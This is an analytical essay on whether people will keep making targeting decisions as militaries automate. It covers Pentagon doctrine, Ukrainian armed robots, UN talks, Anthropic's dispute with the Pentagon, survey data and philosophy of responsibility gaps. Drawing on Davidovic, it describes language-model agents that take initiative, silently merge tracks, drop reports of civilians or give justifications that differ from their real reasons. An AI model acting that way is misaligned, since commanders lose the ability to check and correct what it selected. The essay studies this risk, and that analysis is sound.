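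The doctrine supports the use of AI but warns against relying too heavily on its output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. It also includes material on reducing civilian harm, added weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking.

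When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, while the official was describing the present. But the official did not say which decisions count as critical. The Phalanx also selects its own targets, so the claim about targeting is true only if "AI" excludes older, rule-based software.

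Another official went further and told NOTUS that the Pentagon maintains in Directive 3000.09 that a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved and does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Officials may well be describing current American practice, but they are wrong to call it a rule.

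How forces use weapons that could act alone is better evidence than these assurances. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a swarm, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. This restraint is real, but it depends on software settings and operating procedures, so a force could drop it without buying a new weapon, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

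### The same order for firepower and supply

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a team that is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up a component of the command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

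It is unclear how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The project's leaders wrote that Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress doesn't act.

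The command's mission seems a smaller change than its name suggests. Its leaders describe the job as building cheap "unmanned capabilities" at scale, which would include remotely operated drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body that buys drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Spending on that scale would probably buy so many drones that the military may struggle to find a pilot for each one.

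On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. The National Law Review reports that the list includes "autonomous fires", "watercraft resupply", combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems. The Army's leaders would hardly have put fires and resupply on one list with one deadline if they believed that machines may carry supplies but must not fire weapons.

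"Autonomous fires" could still mean several things. The term might reasonably describe a rocket launcher that drives to its firing position and reloads itself, even if an officer chose every target. It might also describe a launcher whose munitions search for targets on their own. Only the second would count against the forecast. The Army's record with its robotic vehicles is also a reason to doubt the deadline.

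### Jamming, numbers and rivals

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let machines choose targets. CSIS identifies the link to a human operator as the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because most of them crash or drift off course once they lose it. If a drone is going to lose its link, either a person has to choose the target beforehand or the drone has to choose it. Ukraine's newer attack drones mostly rely on the pilot to choose beforehand, which works for a tank the pilot has already seen but not for one that appears after the link is lost.

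The number of drones also matters, though less than people often assume. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and hitting a target with one small attack drone typically takes three to six people. One flies it, another watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. Automating the commander's decision would save at most one person, and a commander can make decisions for several drones in turn. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a reason to automate the flying and the watching first, and to automate the decision only when targets appear faster than the commander can consider them.

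Missiles can already arrive too fast for a person to decide whether to fire, which is why navies use the automated Phalanx gun. The same may become true of drone swarms, and the doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The case for giving the decision to a machine is weaker for a planned strike on a bridge, where the staff have days and the machine would save minutes.

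Fear of rivals adds to this. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. Tan writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says in one place that no one has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement may use a stricter definition, since CSIS has in mind a drone that also plans its own route and works out how to reach a goal. The usual definition doesn't require that, so if the Ukrainian account is right, Russia has already crossed the line set in the forecast.

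Such accounts are hard to verify because a strike looks much the same from the ground whether a person or a program chose the target. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that attacked retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputed this and has stated that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

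Governments may act on their suspicions anyway. In his June memorandum, Trump accused competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He presumably meant China and Russia, but he named no country and gave no examples. American officials have said the US may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government that believes its rival has removed people from targeting has the same motive to do so itself, even if that belief is wrong.

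### Law, reliability and commanders

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions. The US argues at the United Nations that these duties already demand human judgement. But the law restrains delegation only loosely, because a commander can make all three assessments before launch and then let a weapon search for targets. The restraint gets stronger as the search gets longer and the area contains more civilians.

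The unreliability of autonomous weapons is probably the main reason humans still make targeting decisions at present. Tan lists the hazards as unexpected interactions with the surroundings, hacking and attacks on the wrong target. Commanders have reason to care about these hazards because, under the new doctrine, they remain responsible for the effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever automated tool they use. They will not want a weapon that behaves unpredictably, but a reliable autonomous weapon would satisfy them. Commanders therefore have reason to limit where, when and what a weapon attacks, but little reason to keep a person approving each target once the software works well.

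According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and its wider policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. The wording of these allied commitments is about as flexible as the American wording. A government could let AI propose or even select some targets and still argue that human involvement was appropriate to the context.

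### The talks at the United Nations

Many governments want a firmer rule. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its latest mandate was to produce recommendations before a review conference in November 2026. At its March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

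The American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference matters because control suggests that someone can influence a weapon while it operates, whereas a commander can exercise judgement in good faith and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall. The Americans repeated their argument that the right level depends on the setting, so a system that defends against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. That is a good argument against one fixed level of control everywhere, but a weaker one against a firm rule for cities.

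The forum works by consensus, so it can't adopt a rule over American objections, and a treaty agreed elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it. The talks may still make autonomous weapons harder to defend diplomatically, but they are unlikely to be enough to keep people involved in American targeting decisions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop its contractual safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

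According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth directed on 27 February that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk", and he soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" condition, although the Lieber Institute notes that the agreement also referred to existing policy on human control. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

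The dispute shows that Pentagon officials would rather break with a major supplier than accept a binding promise about putting Claude in weapons that choose their own targets, which is a reason to doubt that their assurances are a settled commitment. It does not prove that they intended to put Claude in such a weapon, since they might have objected to any supplier limiting what the armed forces may lawfully do. The dispute also shows that one company can do little to restrain a customer that has other suppliers.

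### How much the public objects

Voters might restrain governments where suppliers cannot. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people to rate from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, chosen to vary in both lethality and automation. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

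| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | AI analyses satellite images to identify enemy supply routes | AI recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes | AI suggests attack options during combat | An AI defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

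In every country, respondents preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. They rated the non-lethal uses similarly regardless of automation. Among the lethal uses, support fell with each increase in automation, and the fully autonomous system received the least support in all nine countries.

Even so, the average rating for that system fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) The question also described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", and the researchers expect more principled opposition to an offensive weapon. Each combination of lethality and automation had only one example, so some differences may reflect the examples chosen. A system that suggests attack options is also decision support in the usual sense, so the first two columns differ less than their labels imply.

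Jungherr and colleagues also found that support for military AI across the six uses was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society, after adjusting for the other attitudes and for age, gender and education. It was 0.17 points higher for each extra point of hawkishness, or readiness to use military force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support (−0.01, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.01).

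That objection did matter to support for the fully autonomous lethal system. In a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, its standardised effect was −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits. Unexpectedly, people who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may regard AI as powerful and expect rivals to use it, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether that is the reason.

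Public opinion therefore favours the division of labour in the forecast but does not strongly enforce it. People are more comfortable with machines that plan evacuations than with machines that kill, but in eight of the nine countries surveyed, the average respondent did not reject machines that kill. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, and support could rise or fall in a country at war or after a widely reported accident.

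### What would count for and against the forecast

Humans will probably keep making targeting decisions for planned strikes, where delegation saves little time. They are least likely to keep making them for attack drones at a front where radio signals are jammed, and Russia may already have delegated those decisions. The outcome is hardest to predict for attacks in places where soldiers and civilians mix, because delegation would bring a large military gain but a mistake could do great harm.

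The revised directive would be useful evidence once people outside the government can read it. A version that kept the senior review and required human approval for attacks near civilians would strongly support the forecast. The forecast would look much weaker if the Pentagon extended the exemption for defensive weapons that target equipment to those that target people, or if the deputy secretary began to waive the review regularly. The annual reports to Congress should show whether officials have approved any offensive weapon that selects its own targets, but the public may not see those reports.

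The Army's autonomous fires will be a more practical test of the forecast. A self-driving launcher that fires only at targets an officer has chosen would be consistent with it. The forecast would be weakened if the launcher's munitions searched an inhabited area for their own targets, unless the officer had the time and information to judge what they found. A change in how crews use existing weapons such as the Altius would matter just as much, and the public may first learn of it from accident investigations.

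The best evidence for the forecast would be a force that kept people deciding on attacks near civilians even though it had reliable target-selecting software and faced heavy jamming. Keeping people in that role while the software is unreliable is much weaker evidence.

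## When does a support function become part of a targeting decision?

The forecast assumes that armed forces can automate support while people keep control of targeting, so it depends on a fairly clear boundary between the two. A supply robot crosses that boundary when someone mounts a machine gun on it, but that change is easy to see and has consequences under American rules. Software that sorts information for commanders is harder to classify, because it can change who is attacked without controlling any weapon.

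### One robot, several cargoes

On 13 July 2026 a Ukrainian brigade announced that a sea drone had put an armed ground robot ashore on Russian-held territory on the Kinburn Spit in southern Ukraine. *'A new era of war begins'* (York, 2026) reports that the brigade knew of no earlier combat mission of this kind. The brigade's video shows the robot landing and firing at a target, but the brigade gave no details of damage or casualties. TWZ's *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether anyone tried to recover the robot.

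The robot's gun turret came from the Ukrainian company DevDroid. eWeek's *Ukraine Deploys Machine Gun Robot From Sea Drone on Russian-Held Shore* reports that the turret uses AI to help operators find targets, and that they fire it remotely at ranges of up to 1,000 metres. By that account, a person still decided what to shoot. The crossing and the drive up the beach were transport, much like a supply run.

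The Kinburn robot may never have carried supplies, but supply robots are easy to arm. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that DevDroid sells ground robots to the Ukrainian military for about $30,000, or around $50,000 with a machine gun. Soldiers in frontline workshops also weld mounts onto small robots and add machine guns, rocket launchers or flamethrowers. Armed missions are still rare, making up about 2 per cent of robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade.

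A robot can also carry explosives to the enemy. The Lowy Institute reports that in January the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of one loaded with twelve anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops sheltering in a building. The Modern War Institute compares such a robot to a guided demolition charge. The robot drives as it would to deliver water, but choosing its destination now means choosing the target. If software picked the delivery points, loading mines instead of water would turn a logistics decision into a targeting decision without any change to the code.

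Some armed robots are used to protect supply transport. CEPA describes robots with machine guns that help destroy Russian drones lying in wait for Ukrainian vehicles. Because these robots use force, they fall outside support functions as soldiers usually understand them.

### What arming a robot triggers

The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover unarmed platforms, even self-driving ones, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the 2012 version referred to "manned and unmanned platforms", while the current one refers to "armed platforms". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, gives an unarmed surveillance drone as an example of what the new wording leaves out. The US Army could therefore make a water-carrying robot fully autonomous without having to satisfy this directive.

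Mounting a gun on the robot brings it under the directive's design and testing rules, and lawyers must review the weapon. Whether it also needs senior review depends on how the gun works rather than how the vehicle drives, so a self-driving robot that fires only at targets an operator has selected is exempt. Officials must record this decision before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares the requirement to a box on a form, which makes it harder for a weapon to go unexamined.

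The gun needs the senior review if it has any mode meant to select and engage targets by itself, unless it is exempt. Commanders cannot avoid the review by changing a weapon in the field. A unit that added target-selecting software to a remotely operated turret would generally need the same approval as a manufacturer proposing a new weapon.

Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment are exempt from senior review, which matters particularly for supply. Scharre noticed that the matching exemption for bases and crewed ships covers only urgent or massed attacks, while this one has no such limit. An American escort robot that never had senior review could therefore shoot down drones around a supply convoy on its own, with an operator watching. That seems reasonable for small drones, but vehicles also count as equipment, so the exemption might cover an approaching truck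 with people inside.

Robots loaded with explosives are harder to classify. The directive excludes mines and hand-guided munitions. A robot that a soldier steers into a bunker by video resembles a hand-guided munition and may be exempt. A robot that searched for a bunker by itself would look much more like an autonomous weapon, even if it carried the same mines.

### Robots that find targets for other weapons

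American planners want robots that can be reconfigured for different jobs. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a February briefing, lists "platform reuse and reconfiguration", modular payloads and shared control software among its goals. One team in the office responsible works on resupply, casualty evacuation, surveillance and the protection of fixed sites, while another works on identifying targets and automating calls for artillery fire. Sharing vehicles and software should save money and simplify training, but it would also make arming a robot a routine change of equipment, which soldiers might not think of as creating a weapon.

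The office also plans to update software close to the front line. Unlike a gun mounted on a robot, a new version of the robot's software can't be seen from the outside. The directive requires testers to check changes made to a weapon after its first operational tests, but it does not require this for an unarmed robot.

An unarmed robot can also contribute directly to an attack. In the U.S. Army plan, ground robots and drones detect and identify targets, then pass "target-quality data" to the artillery's command system for "immediate prosecution", meaning a prompt strike. The plan does not specify who checks the identification before the artillery fires. A scout robot has no weapon, so the directive does not apply to it as a platform. Yet if its software mislabels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, the artillery may destroy the lorry.

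The Modern War Institute proposes groups of robots in which some carry cargo or casualties, others jam enemy signals and others provide fire support. Drones overhead would supply the ground robots with navigation and targeting data. The same video might help a cargo robot avoid a ditch and show another robot where to shoot. Labelling each vehicle "support" or "combat" would reveal little about such a group, because targeting would depend on information that all the vehicles share.

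### Davidovic's argument about language-model agents

The philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a person can approve a strike without having made the judgement behind it. She examines AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. She is most concerned about data fusion, which combines radar tracks, drone video, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture of the battlefield.

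Older fusion software needs inputs in standard formats, and its designers have to anticipate what it should look for. An agent is more flexible. If a commander says in the middle of an operation that a hostage may be in one of several trucks, the agent could search every video feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes. Davidovic attributes this flexibility to four features, and she thinks each one moves decisions from people to software.

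An agent with initiative can send another sensor to look, or accept a less certain identification, without checking with the operator. If shade from trees changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle last time, the agent might accept a poorer match this time. The agent also decides when to consult a person. Designers can write rules for that, but a language model would still have to interpret them.

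The agent also interprets conflicting evidence. A drone might show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel implies a different number. The agent could treat the mismatch as significant instead of averaging the figures, but a commander may not be able to trace how it reached its conclusion.

A goal-seeking agent breaks an order, such as keeping control of the air over a sector, into smaller tasks and reorders them as events change. The sensors then look for different things depending on how the agent interprets the commander's intention. Its memory lets it rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. If it handles two apparently identical situations differently, an observer can't easily tell whether it used more information or made a mistake.

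People disagree about what "context-appropriate human judgement and control" requires, but Davidovic argues that, at a minimum, someone explaining and justifying a strike should be able to point to human judgement as a key part of the answer. Data fusion and analysis often explain why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent did that work, she concludes, the agent's selections would be the main explanation for the strike, and the officer's approval would not meet the standard. This argument doesn't depend on agents making more mistakes than people, so even a correct strike could fail the standard.

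### Three objections and her replies

People design and test these agents, and many diplomats already accept that some human judgement can come before deployment. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step. But because an agent revises its plans as circumstances and its memory change, she thinks the intentions of developers and commanders are too remote from the outcome to explain it.

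Davidovic takes seriously the objection that people could supervise the agent while it works, because real supervision would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgement. But she doubts that people could follow so many decisions without another AI system to help them. They would then be judging whether the agents were working properly, which is a different question from whether a truck is a lawful target. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

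Davidovic uses an example to answer the most obvious objection, that an officer still makes the final decision. A police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The prosecutor made the formal decision, but the police officer's omission best explains the mistake. A commander who sees only what an agent has selected is in a similar position to the prosecutor.

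The comparison works well for missing information, but it also shows that her standard is ambiguous. She first requires human judgement to be a *key* part of the explanation, but in answering this objection she requires only that it be *at least* a part. An officer who rejects a third of the proposed strikes is surely part of the reason the others go ahead, which would meet the weaker standard but perhaps not the stronger one. Her argument is most convincing when the officer approves nearly everything and has no other source of information.

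### How far the conclusion reaches

Davidovic concludes that only some military AI agents are unfit for use, particularly those that fuse data or manage battles where the result may be lethal. She thinks human control can still reduce other risks, such as errors by image-recognition software that selects targets for one-way attack drones.

She considers a ban on the unfit agents unrealistic, because industry already uses similar ones and defence ministries are investing in them. She recommends better testing, safeguards that a language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work. Her position on a ban is hard to reconcile with the rest of her argument, because if human judgement is a condition of using force justifiably, it remains one even when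 a ban is unlikely.

Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have got with such agents. Her main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, which combines data from thousands of sensors and can recommend actions. She knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it, but she does have good evidence that the Pentagon wants such agents. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a Pentagon innovation unit then offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Her argument is therefore mainly a warning about where support software is heading.

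### The case for software that filters

Commanders have never seen all the information their forces collect. Staff officers decide which reports to pass on, summarise them and rank possible targets. If this filtering were enough to remove judgement from a commander's approval, that judgement would have been missing long before AI agents existed.

This objection is strong against the idea that the approver must personally judge everything, but weaker against Davidovic, because a staff officer's filtering is itself human judgement and can help explain a strike. A commander can ask an analyst what she left out, and the analyst should know to mention a nearby school without being told. An agent can also answer that question, but its answer may not match what it did. Ordinary software that hides low-confidence detections also displaces some human judgement, but engineers can inspect its fixed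 threshold before anyone uses the software. New agents probably differ from old software in degree rather than in kind.

A military could also test each function separately and approve only those that work. This suits a narrow task, such as recognising tanks in thermal images, because testers can count the errors. It suits data fusion less well, because mistakes can arise between functions that each passed their own test. For example, the recognition software might correctly report that a vehicle is "probably" a rocket launcher, and the fusion agent might drop the word "probably" from its summary.

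The Pentagon also may not be testing and monitoring each function thoroughly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten AI projects, whose functions included identifying targets and helping with tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use.

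Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, which come from a memo and are not binding. The staffing figures are more worrying, because the division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Separate certification could work in theory, but would need many more people to do the checking.

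The best argument for agents is that they might prevent wrongful attacks. Suppose the brigade at the river crossing wants to strike tanks beside a farmhouse, and a patrol reported an hour earlier that a family was sheltering there. A tired analyst might miss the report among hundreds of others, while an agent might connect it to the drone video and warn the commander, who would then have more information to judge with. But the agent might also discard the report as out of date, and the commander would never learn of it. Trials comparing agents with human analysts could show which happens more often. Even if the agents did well, that would not fully meet Davidovic's standard, which concerns who made the judgement as well as how accurate it was.

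### A test for borderline functions

The current rules do not make clear which information software counts as part of targeting. Tan finds it unclear how the directive would classify agents that combine data and propose courses of action. CSIS wants the directive to cover software as well as munitions, but describes this change in two ways that would have very different effects. Its formal definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude an agent that combines data and sends the results to an officer for approval. CSIS also writes that the changed directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include the software that sends shells to the guns.

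Under a more useful test, a function belongs to targeting in practice if a mistake in its output could change who is attacked and the person approving the attack would have no way of noticing. Such a function deserves the same scrutiny as a weapon, even if it runs on an unarmed robot or a headquarters computer. The forecast would fail in substance if machines took over many of these functions, even if an officer still signed every strike order.

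| Function | Would a different output change who is attacked? | Could the approver notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a robot loaded with water | No | The question does not arise |
| Counting the shells in a depot | Occasionally, if a false shortage leads planners to another target | Usually, once the gun crews report what they have |
| Choosing where a robot loaded with mines will go | Yes | Yes, if someone checks the destination first |
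| Marking a shape as a soldier on an operator's screen | Yes | Often, because the operator can see the shape too |
| Sending artillery a location and the label "rocket launcher" | Yes | Not without the video behind the label |
| Merging two sensor tracks into one vehicle | Yes, if the second vehicle is an ambulance | Not if the display shows only one vehicle |
| Leaving a report of civilians out of a summary | Yes | Not without access to the original report |

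Merging tracks can affect a commander's decision to strike, although it seems the most technical function in the table and few people would call it a moral decision. Davidovic gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour while a camera measures 38. An agent might reasonably conclude that both sensors are following the same vehicle and merge the tracks. But if the radar had picked up a tank and the camera an ambulance behind it, the commander would approve the strike believing the tank was alone.

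People can usually spot a wrong label more easily than a missing fact. The operator of a turret like the one at Kinburn can reject a marker that the software has put on a fisherman, because the fisherman is on the screen. If a summary leaves out a report, nothing prompts the commander reading it to ask about that report.

The first part of the test needs a narrow reading, because almost all logistics affects who is attacked in some way. A late fuel delivery, for example, might cancel a strike. The errors that matter most would direct force at people the approver did not mean to attack. The answer also depends on location. Merging two tracks poses little risk to civilians in a desert area they have left, but much more on a road out of a besieged town.

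Designers can give approvers a better chance to notice mistakes. They can show both original tracks beside the merged one, keep discarded reports easy to open, and write a fixed rule that sends any report of civilians near a target to the approver, regardless of the language model's output. Each of these measures takes up some of the time that the software was meant to save. Even with them in place, we know only that an approver could notice a mistake, and experiments on oversight are needed to find out how often people do.

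## Can moral responsibility for killing be passed to a machine?

No machine in use today can take over moral responsibility for a killing. For responsibility to pass to a machine, the machine would have to become responsible and the person who delegated the decision would have to stop being responsible. These are separate conditions, so the machine's inability to be responsible does not mean that a commander must be to blame.

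Several people can be responsible for the same death, and sometimes nobody is. Someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder, but this does not make the assassin less responsible. When lightning kills a hiker, usually nobody is responsible. A commander who leaves a decision to software might therefore keep the responsibility, share it with other people, or leave nobody to blame.

### The principle agreed at the United Nations

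In 2019 the governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons endorsed a set of guiding principles. One is that human responsibility for decisions on using weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

Machines cannot be held accountable, because no inquiry can discipline a drone. The statement that human responsibility "must be retained" is a rule for governments, which could follow it by naming an officer who has to explain each strike. This rule does not follow from the fact about machines alone, since it may be that nobody is held accountable for a strike. The rule also needs the moral premise that somebody ought to be accountable for every use of force.

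If "responsibility" here means moral blame, a government can only partly ensure that the principle holds. It can order an officer to answer for a strike, but the order can't make her blameworthy if she acted well on the information she had.

### Testing a machine against the conditions

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, summarised the usual conditions for responsibility as suitable control over one's actions and their results, knowledge of the relevant facts, and the ability to choose freely among alternatives. Calling someone responsible means either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that others may fittingly resent, thank, blame or praise them. A loitering munition that dives on whatever its software classifies as an enemy tank meets few of these conditions.

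The munition has what the philosopher Miller (2025) calls "machine control", meaning that it processes data, selects among options, corrects itself through feedback and works with some independence. Human control also requires free will, an understanding of what one is controlling, and the ability to respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. The munition can adjust its dive when the tank turns, but it can't judge the attack to be wrong and break off for that reason.

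A machine's knowledge is just as limited. Miller argues that designers can't program a machine to recognise innocence, so they have to use stand-ins that sensors can detect. For example, a machine might be programmed to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in uniforms of a certain colour, with nobody else close by. More training can make the machine better at detecting the stand-ins without giving it any grasp of why a death would be wrong. A language-model agent comes closer, because it can discuss the law on surrender in detail. People disagree about whether such an agent understands what it is discussing, so knowledge is probably the condition for moral responsibility that machines have the best case for meeting.

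A munition may keep a log, but it can't answer for its reasons. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence studies centre, argues that AI systems can record the information they considered and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people do. Such records help investigators question the commander, but they don't enable the machine to defend or regret what it did. A language-model agent can offer a justification, but that may not be the actual reason for its action.

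In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) examined the condition of fitness for blame most closely. He imagined docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it, and argued that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would have to matter so much to us that, if the robot later proved innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it, which nobody would feel about scrapping a munition.

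Sparrow's test may be too narrow, since we might reasonably blame a person who was unable to suffer. We also can't easily establish whether a machine is conscious, so Miller's flat denial that AI systems are conscious is less certain than his other points. But present-day weapons fail so many other conditions for responsibility that we can conclude they aren't responsible without settling that question.

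### The minority view

Zárdai (2023) argues in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that a sufficiently human-like machine could be morally responsible. It would need the capacities that make healthy adults responsible, including reasoning, decision-making and intentional action. He assumes that a machine with all of these would also have conscious experience.

Zárdai argues that running on a program would not disqualify a machine from moral responsibility, drawing on a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black intends to shoot Jones, and scientists have secretly put a chip in Black's brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. Black shoots without wavering, so the chip never activates. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, and Zárdai concludes that a fully determined machine could be responsible too. Some philosophers reject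 this conclusion because they think responsibility requires a kind of freedom that no determined being has.

Even so, Zárdai wants a ban on building such machines for war. A machine without human-like capacities can't make the moral judgements that killing requires, and it would be cruel to create one with those capacities just to send it to kill and die. Sparrow observed that if our machines were moral persons, we should mourn them as we mourn soldiers. A machine that could accept responsibility would therefore no longer spare an army the moral burden of casualties, though it might still react faster than a person and keep fighting without a radio link. The commander who sent it might also remain responsible, as a person who hires an assassin does.

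### Matthias's learning machines

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias, who was writing mainly about civilian machines. He began with the usual practice, in which the operator is responsible for the results if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual in effect transfers control to the operator by making the machine predictable.

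Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. Matthias described a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Some of these systems learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and concluded that it would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap in law and morality.

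His argument applies best to weapons that learn while in use. Miller points out that designers can make a weapon more predictable by preventing it from learning during a mission. A munition with fixed software may still surprise its makers when it encounters an unfamiliar vehicle, but they can test it before launch knowing that its software will not change afterwards.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow turned the gap into an argument against a class of weapons. He imagined a drone that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The drone has not misidentified them. It knows they are surrendering and bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much or because it wants revenge for other robots. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should stand trial for the drone's attack,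 and his argument has five premises, of which he leaves the last unstated:

1. Fighting justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in a war.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible for that either.
4. The weapon itself can't be responsible.
5. There is nobody else who could be.

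If all five are true, using such weapons is wrong. Sparrow bases the requirement of responsibility partly on respect. He thinks that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also argues, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits.

Programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it accepts the risk. And the more a weapon learns from experience, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

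Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish her for a choice she did not control.

This part of Sparrow's argument requires a machine with enough autonomy to relieve the commander of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself. He offers child soldiers as evidence that this middle region exists, because they can make decisions that no adult controls but don't fully understand what those decisions mean. He expected robots to enter this region and stay there for the foreseeable future.

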